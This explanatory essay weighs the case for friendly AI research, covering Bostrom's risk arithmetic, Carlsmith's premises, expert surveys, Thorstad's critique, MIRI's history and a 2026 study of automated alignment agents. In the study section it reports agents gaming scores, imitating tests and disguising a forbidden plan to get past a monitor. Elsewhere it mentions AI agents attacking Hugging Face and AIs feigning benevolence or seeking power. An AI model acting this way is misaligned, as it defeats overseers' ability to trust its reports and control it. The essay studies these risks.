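Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, though only as a basis for discussion. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

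The probabilities in this reasoning are subjective, meaning they depend on what people know at the time. When the first atomic bomb was ready, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the first explosion as an existential risk because people then could not rule it out. By the same standard, superintelligence can be an existential risk today even if it turns out to be harmless.

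Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war kills only slightly more people, but he thought it would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many such lives there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

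Bostrom concluded from this that total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing powerful technology, including AI, as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only a small part of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

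People who are not utilitarians can accept this too, since the lives could be valuable for their friendships or achievements as well as their happiness. But they have to agree that the value of many lives adds up, and that a life does not matter much less for being in the future. Bostrom thought his conclusion could still hold if future lives were discounted somewhat, but it would be hard to reconcile with a steady annual discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life today.

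In a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom recommended a rule of thumb called "maxipok", under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this rule even for people who care mainly about the far future, because it finds that many other projects have a similar expected value.

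### The price of a life

The value of friendly AI research, on this reasoning, is a product:

fall in the probability of catastrophe × what the catastrophe would destroy

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that $10 million of research would cut it by one part in a million, to 9.99999 per cent. That is a drop of one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, the research saves 800 expected lives, at $12,500 each. The 800 is an average over possible outcomes. The research would almost certainly save nobody, but it would have one chance in ten million of saving everybody. Even so, $12,500 is cheap compared with the safety rules that regulators in rich countries often approve, which cost millions of dollars for each death they prevent.

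If the catastrophe would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the same research saves a billion expected lives, at one cent each. Bostrom used 10¹⁶ as a conservative figure in 2013, assuming that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, each for a century. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Thorstad argues in his series that such estimates are inflated.

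The example's weakest number is the one part in a million, which is invented. If the research cut the risk by one part in a billion instead, each present life saved would cost $12.5 million, and the project would no longer look like a bargain. The research also may not lower the risk at all. The 10 per cent is a judgement too, but people have at least tried to estimate it.

### Multiplying the premises

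Nobody can calculate the risk from past cases, because there has never been a superintelligence. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, therefore divided the danger into six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to make such AIs safe than to make unsafe ones that still look attractive to use.
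4. Some of the AIs in use seek power in unintended and very harmful ways.
5. They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently.
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the six probabilities. The result was about 5 per cent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

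The range is wide because two people who disagree only moderately about each premise can reach very different conclusions when the probabilities are multiplied. If six premises each have a probability of 61 per cent, the product is about 5 per cent. At 46 per cent each, it is about 1 per cent, and at 86 per cent each, it is about 40 per cent.

One objection to this method is that dividing an event into many stages biases the answer downwards. People hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, so each extra stage lowers the estimate. If someone divides an event into ten stages and cautiously gives each a probability of 80 per cent, the product is only about 11 per cent.

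People also find it hard to take full account of the earlier stages when they estimate the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that AI developers are careless. If they are, each of six stages towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 30 per cent chance. The average for each stage is 60 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives about 5 per cent. But the true probability of disaster is about 27 per cent, because careless developers are likely to fail at every stage. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since anyone who assumes that the earlier stages went badly should give the later ones a higher probability.

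A single overall guess has the opposite weakness, because a vivid story can seem likely when nobody has checked its steps. Carlsmith recast his argument as three premises and again got about 5 per cent. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. His estimate also leaves out some dangers, such as an AI that does not seek power itself but gives too much of it to the wrong people.

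Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined the evidence for claims close to Carlsmith's premises. She concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that AIs seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

In "AI Survival Stories" (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive, and what could go wrong with each way of surviving. They consider four:

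- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AIs have goals that do not lead them to destroy us.
- People can reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

Each of these could fail. Researchers might overcome a scientific barrier, especially if AIs do much of the research. A ban has to hold in every country with the means to break it. Conflicts over resources could make an AI dangerous even if it doesn't want to harm anyone. Detection has to keep working for as long as dangerous AIs might exist, and OpenAI was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

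Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail, so doubting each one raises the estimated probability of disaster. If each independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing, that probability is about 6 per cent. It rises to 41 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance of failing, and to 66 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Someone who doubts each of Carlsmith's premises will therefore get a low number, while someone with the same evidence who doubts each survival story will get a high one. It makes sense to try both methods and be suspicious if the answers are far apart.

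### What experts estimate

The most widely cited figures come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent, a mean of 16.2 per cent and a range from 0 to 100 per cent. The mean would be the right number for an expected-value calculation if every respondent deserved equal weight, but it is more than three times the typical respondent's answer.

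Some prominent people in the field give higher numbers, though they are often estimating different things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which need not mean extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who estimated the probability of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

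The definition of a catastrophe also makes a large difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that 18 of the risks had a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual, and that five did if practical precautions were taken. But the study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and humanity could recover from either.

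The estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the event, probably in part because people who worry about the subject are more likely to attend. AI researchers may be biased the other way, since they have reasons to believe their work is safe.

Language models' answers vary much less than people's. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models from 33 developers gave a median of 10 per cent on the survey question, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement adds little to the evidence, because the models learned from much the same human writing and their answers are therefore not independent.

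The experts disagree mostly about what will happen and why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists rarely differed about present facts, and both Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy treated human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and expected countermeasures to follow. Yampolskiy expected AIs to keep improving and modifying themselves, and thought that people would get no second chance. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but if the finding holds more widely, new evidence could narrow the range of estimates.

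Until then, an informed person could defend a probability of 1 per cent or 50 per cent. One in a billion is much harder to defend, because it requires near certainty that at least one of Carlsmith's premises is false.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a version with the philosopher Blaise Pascal as the victim. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Pascal an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. Multiplying probabilities by stakes seems to require Pascal to give up the wallet, but hardly anyone thinks he should.

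Critics suspect that the case for friendly AI research works the same way, with 10¹⁶ future lives in place of the mugger's reward. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk, mentions a similar worry about "fanaticism", or giving too much weight to tiny probabilities of astronomical gains.

Defenders answer that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. Pascal has no reason to believe the mugger, whereas many AI researchers put the danger at 5 per cent or more. People buy insurance against much less likely events. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They argue that, given the stakes, even people who think the fears about AI are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them.

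This reply is right about the catastrophe, but a donor is paying to reduce its probability, in the example above by one in ten million. Small probabilities can still justify action. A seat belt is very unlikely to save your life on any one journey, but it is worth wearing because the small benefits add up over many journeys. If the effects of research added up this way, a hundred thousand projects like the one in the example would lower the risk from 10 per cent to 9.

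A project resembles the mugging more closely when it looks worthwhile only because of the astronomical number of future lives. Suppose the $10 million would cut the risk by one part in a trillion. Counting only people alive today, each expected life saved would cost $1.25 billion, which is absurd. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives, each would cost $1,000, and the project would look excellent. Nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one part in a trillion, raises it by as much or has no effect, so a calculation like this gives little guidance. The original example avoids this problem because it is good value for present people alone, provided that someone can support its estimate of one part in a million.

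### Does persistent risk shrink the prize?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning and still denies that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. He begins with a simple model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

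v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that research removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does not affect later centuries. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it secures this century, worth v, and the same uncertain future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The gain from the research is

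fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk has cancelled out. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. Removing a tenth of a 2 per cent risk raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries. Either way, the gain is a tenth of a century. A high risk doesn't increase the gain in this model because it also means that humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy a great future. People who think the risk is very high often see its size as a reason to give it priority.

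Under this model, the value in the earlier example is no longer astronomical, but the case for the research still holds. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, a century contains the equivalent of ten billion lives. Removing a millionth of this century's risk is then worth 10,000 lives, at a cost of $1,000 per life. That is far less than a billion lives, but still very good value. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so.

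He also considers whether more optimistic assumptions would restore the astronomical figure. One is that later centuries will be worth more because more people will live better lives. If the next century is worth twice as much as the present one, the one after that three times as much, and so on, then removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of a century. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every century doesn't help much either, since that is worth five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20 per cent.

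The most promising assumption is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls permanently to a low level. Thorstad calculated the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk under this assumption, if the risk is 20 per cent a century until the period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
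|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

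Thorstad doubts that humanity will soon become so safe. People might grow wiser, for example by uniting to protect everyone's interests instead of each nation's own. But he estimates that unity would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to several nations, because each already contains at least a twentieth of the world's population. The argument needs a much larger increase. New safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could direct them towards it.

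Defenders of friendly AI research reply more specifically that a friendly superintelligence might itself end the time of perils. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), citing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, suggests that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. If such an AI arrived this century and cut the later risk to 0.01 per cent a century, reducing today's risk by a tenth would be worth about 200 centuries by Thorstad's own formula. Even with only a one-in-ten chance of this happening, the expected gain would be about 20 centuries, or 200 times what the simple model gives.

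Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. His objection is therefore weaker against friendly AI research than against work on asteroids or nuclear war, where success would leave most other dangers in place. But for this reply to work, the machine would have to keep stopping wars, engineered diseases and unfriendly rivals for thousands of centuries. In the version Thorstad cites from Bostrom, a single entity controls human civilisation, which many people would consider a danger in itself.

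### If only present people count

Some people think we have no duty to bring people into existence. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists now or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but it does not harm the descendants they would have had, because those descendants never exist.

Bostrom considered how this would affect his argument. In 2003 he estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He called this a very large disaster, but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but would not automatically take priority over every other aim. A donor would have to compare costs, and the best choice might depend on what that donor was well placed to do.

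The research in the example passes this test, since its cost of $12,500 a life counted only people alive today. If each person would otherwise lose 40 years, that is about $310 per year of life. Thorstad's objection also matters less on this view, because what happens in later centuries makes little difference to people who will be dead by then. But the case now depends heavily on the estimates, because if the research is a thousand times less effective than the example assumes, the value of a vast future can no longer make up for it.

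A person-affecting view also changes how long it is worth waiting for safety. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some people alive now would live to benefit from very advanced technology, perhaps because it would halt ageing. If so, people could die during a delay whom the technology would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. With 8 billion alive, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. If a friendly superintelligence could prevent almost all deaths, lowering the risk by one point would justify a delay of only about 16 months, compared with the ten million years that Bostrom calculated for total utilitarians. If there were only one chance in ten that it could do so, the justified delay would be about 13 years. People who care only about those now alive therefore have good reason to support safety research that does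 not delay the technology, but much less reason to support a very long pause.

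## Can useful research be done before the machine exists?

Safety research avoids delaying AI only if researchers finish it before developers need it. Between 2001 and 2012, that meant studying a machine nobody knew how to build. People who wanted to start anyway mainly argued that there might not be enough time later.

### Why start early

Some research can be divided among a large team, but not research in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose learning to build a friendly AI takes 20 years of such sequential research, and people get 5 years' warning of a superintelligence. The research must then begin 15 years before the warning, when many people will still think the danger is imaginary. Money can't make up for a late start, because extra researchers can't begin one step until someone has finished the previous one.

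The example depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence. If the dependent steps take only 4 years and many people can share the rest, a 5-year warning might be long enough. The warning could also be very short. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, an appeal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), said that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 or 150 years away, and that progress would probably speed up near the end, leaving little time to change the direction of research.

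Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is a reason to start early. If it might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, research finished in year 9 helps in both cases, while research finished in year 40 helps only in the second. He claimed this only when other things are equal. In "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk", an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord (2014) examined cases where they are not.

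| Kind of work | Best time | Ord's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | Early | Correcting a mistake saves more effort if most of the work is still to come |
| Training people and improving organisations | Early | The improvement has longer to pay off |
| Recruiting and raising money | Early | Recruits can bring in more recruits |
| Research with many dependent steps | Fairly early | Extra people cannot make up for lost time |
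| Other research on a specific danger | Late | People can see the danger more clearly when it is close |

Ord used the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing distant dangers clearly. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on recruitment or direction could have ten times as much.

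He allowed for some early technical research, because it could show whether the danger was credible and attract academics to the subject. One reader added that actual research attracts people who want to do it, unlike talk about research, which attracts people who like talking.

Ord was least sure about the dependent steps, which the 20-year example relies on. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He also assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the danger comes sooner, early technical research was worth more than he estimated.

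### Overpopulation on Mars

The usual objection to an early start is that we know too little, so even if friendly AI is important, people who work on it now will fail or produce nonsense. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version in an interview that appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, which might become a serious problem in hundreds of years. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he pointed out that nobody had landed there yet. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he later told a US Senate forum that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped".

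Overpopulation is a convenient comparison because it develops slowly. The settlers could count themselves, notice the problem decades in advance and try another remedy if one failed. A superintelligence might not allow a second attempt, which makes it more like the air supply for the first people to land. Engineers have to get that right before anyone goes, and they can because they know what people breathe and what the atmosphere of Mars contains. Nobody had comparable knowledge of a superintelligence, so Ng's objection still holds under this comparison, at least as a doubt about what early research could achieve.

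Yudkowsky took this doubt seriously in the 2006 draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but replied that being unable to make progress on friendly AI would not mean that we didn't need it. A tenth-century peasant with tuberculosis needed a cure, though he had no hope of inventing one. If research was stuck, Yudkowsky argued, people should work out how to get it unstuck as fast as possible. He suspected that much of the necessary knowledge already existed but was scattered across subjects such as decision theory, evolutionary biology and cognitive psychology, and that no course of study brought it together.

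He also cited a "ten-year rule" that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing symphonies at 4 but took another 13 years to compose outstanding ones. To make progress on friendly AI, people would therefore have to start training full-time years before anyone urgently needed them.

The peasant's case shows that a problem can be urgent and still unsolvable, so it is no argument for spending money on such a problem. The point about training is better, because people can usefully train before they can solve the problem, and Ord's reasoning supports it. But Mozart had teachers, and listeners who could tell him when a symphony was bad, whereas a friendly AI researcher in 2006 had no machine to practise on and few ways to discover that an idea was wrong.

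Yudkowsky thought that too much money could do harm. If the Gates Foundation suddenly offered $100 million for research on friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the likely result would be "a mess of false solutions". He did want considerably more funding than the field then had, but as multi-year grants to promising young researchers who were already interested. He agreed with his critics that the field was not ready for a large programme but, unlike them, thought that research should not wait.

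### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an American AI developer, wanted to learn about safety by building things. His OpenCog project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The Singularity Institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and had given him the title of director of research. But when he wrote about the project in 2010, people influenced by the institute told him that building an AGI without a proof of its safety was practically the same as killing everyone.

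Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear logical argument for this view. He therefore put one together himself:

1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
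3. An AGI above a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself so quickly that people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Such a machine will probably not respect people's right to exist unless its builders have designed it to be provably friendly.

Goertzel thought the first claim was reasonably plausible but found the other three much less convincing. Human values have changed throughout history and exist in many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought an AGI could improve itself very rapidly, but only after it had obviously become as intelligent as a very smart person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.

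Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. A proof about a real computer depends on the laws of physics, which scientists might revise. It also needs an exact definition of "safe", and people understand ideas like safety mostly through experience. Goertzel had sketched a design that might allow a proof, but the design needed far too much computing power. He suspected that any practical system with a high level of general intelligence would have to be partly unpredictable.

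He proposed building artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their intelligence. Researchers would form a theory from what they observed, and humanity would then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people using early AGIs. He also thought that people would die if development stopped, because AGI could cure diseases.

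Goertzel had a good answer to those who accused him of planning mass murder, but the case for friendly AI research doesn't depend on their claim. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, and a serious possibility of that is enough to justify some research. The fragility argument was also more about programmers leaving out something important than about humanlike values changing after someone had installed them.

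The institute had answered part of Goertzel's criticism of proofs in its 2010 summary. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to prove only what a machine was trying to do, not what would happen in the world, and such a proof can remain valid through many unexpected events in the machine's surroundings. But it would still need an exact definition of a friendly goal, so Goertzel's point about vague ideas still applies.

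One objection to learning from robot butlers is that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful. Goertzel's plan works best if machines gain power slowly enough for their faults to appear while people can still correct them.

### Can safety be added later?

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser argued about MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and now the head of Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, shows why they disagreed about early theoretical work.

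Yudkowsky knew of no technique for making an arbitrary powerful system friendly, so he did not expect to hand safety results to whichever project was about to build an AGI. He thought its builders would have to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about its behaviour. He also said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other methods.

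Steinhardt argued that the more technical work safety researchers do, the longer builders can wait to add safety. Including it from the beginning makes the technical work easier, but someone has to persuade the builders to do so. Amodei asked why an AI should be dangerous just because it contained a neural network that nobody fully understood, such as one for recognising objects. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with that example, but not with using similar methods to choose how a machine would modify itself.

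They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky imagined drawing from a barrel a thousand times without a failure. He would trust the next draw to have less than one chance in a thousand of failing, and a standard rule puts the chance at 1 in 1,002. But this works only if every draw comes from the same barrel. Simulations and the real world would be different barrels, so thousands of successful simulated tests might provide little evidence about how a superintelligence would act in the world. Steinhardt agreed that a superintelligence would need much more work than existing systems, but he didn't think theorem-proving software could do all of it.

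Much as Muehlhauser expected, developers trained very large neural networks and added most of the safety measures afterwards. This left little use for theories about designing a different kind of machine from the start.

### What the early theory produced

MIRI's mathematicians found that keeping a machine's goals fixed while it rewrites itself is hard even in theory, although Yudkowsky had thought in 2004 that the theory was relatively straightforward. They studied an idealised machine that changes itself only if it can prove the change is safe. To build a successor that reasons by the same rules, the machine needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, because it can't check in advance everything the successor will do. Since both machines use the same rules, it has to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

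Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, creates a problem for a machine that must prove changes to itself are safe. If a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P, whatever P is. A machine that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could therefore prove that any change was safe, including a fatal one. A machine can safely trust a successor that uses weaker rules, but that successor would have to make the next one weaker still.

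MIRI also studied how a machine should reason about mathematical claims it has not had time to prove. In 2016 its researchers published a method called logical induction, which gives such claims probabilities that behave like prices in a betting market. The prices improve over time, so that no gambler with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. The method showed that such reasoning is possible in principle, but it is far too slow for practical use.

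These results usefully made some vague problems exact, but they did not give a programmer a way to build a friendly machine. In his comment on *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Allen had complained of much the same gap.

In 2017 MIRI began a more practical programme, most of which it kept private. The researchers wanted a new basis for AI that did not depend on *gradient descent*, which trains a network through many small adjustments and is used for almost all modern AI. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether the cause was how they had done the research, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given when they expected AGI.

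Soares was judging only the private programme, not the earlier public mathematics. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called the institute's Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee, who is hardly a neutral judge, also admitted that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute as a whole had by then become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its main work.

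The nearsightedness Ord describes explains much of this record. The early theorists pictured a machine that would edit its own code and could prove things about that code. Developers instead built networks whose behaviour nobody could read from the code, and a theorem about provable changes does not obviously apply to them.

### AIs that do alignment research

Much of the practical work on alignment has come from experiments with real models, and by 2026 AIs were doing some of those experiments. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced several safety faults with little human help. In August a larger study tested how far such agents could get alone.

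Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small language models. These included deception, seeking power, leaking private information and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

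The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model scores 0.4 out of 1 and training raises this to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which rewards balanced improvement. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another scores 30 per cent overall, rather than the 50 per cent an ordinary average would give, and a method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

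The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their leading methods also improved performance on an extra test that the agents never saw, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost all cases, they also improved behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

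For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents found a better method for every one of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus computing for the training, while one person earned $1,200 for eight hours.

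The contest favored the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison, but it does show that cheap agents can try many more ideas than people can.

The researchers also tried something closer to what AI companies do. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and in about 60 hours raised that version's score in simulated conversations to 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the test covered only the same ten faults.

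The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. Others imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from this cheating, but the researchers caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

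### Was the early theory needed?

The agents mostly built on methods from the past few years. Nearly all their work on sycophancy, for example, extended a technique from 2023, and most of their work on power-seeking used *preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Researchers developed these techniques on real language models, and neither depends on Löb's theorem or on a machine that proves its own changes safe. So far, the history supports Goertzel, because people learned to correct many faults by studying early systems, without finishing the theory first.

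Researchers still had to know which faults to look for, and Friendly AI writers were warning about machines that seek power or pretend to be safe long before anyone could test for either. Some of that early work may have been useful as what Ord calls course setting, even though the mathematics did not supply the remedies. It is hard to say how useful it was, because researchers might have noticed the same faults once they had models to study.

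The study also doesn't show that experiments will be enough for a superintelligence. The agents succeeded on faults that people already knew how to measure, but a new or very rare fault has no test. The study did not check whether the improvements would last through long training on other tasks. The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a bolder title than the paper, but both limit their main conclusion to well-characterized failures. Both cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems where people can't reliably judge the answers, because the researchers' mistakes may go unnoticed.

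Automated research could still greatly change the timing argument. If agents could do 20 years of steps that must be done in order ten times as fast, the work would take 2 years, well within a 5-year warning. That speed is easiest to imagine when an experiment takes half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only when AIs work for days at a time, and each attempt to correct one could then require many long experiments. They worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability. If so, a late start would remain dangerous even with a very large number of automated researchers.

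## Is friendly AI research the right response?

Someone can accept that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous and still think friendly AI research is the wrong response. Rival proposals are about as old as the research, and each depends on its own assumptions.

| Response | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI research | People can work out how to give a machine good goals before anyone builds an unfriendly one |
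| Tool AI | An AI that only advises is useful enough that developers will not build ones that act |
| Restriction | Governments can agree to stop or slow development, and can catch anyone who cheats |
| Smarter people first | Cleverer people would speed up safety more than danger, and there is time for them to grow up |

Showing that one response would fail does not show that another would succeed, so defenders of any response have to compare it with the others.

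### Tool AI

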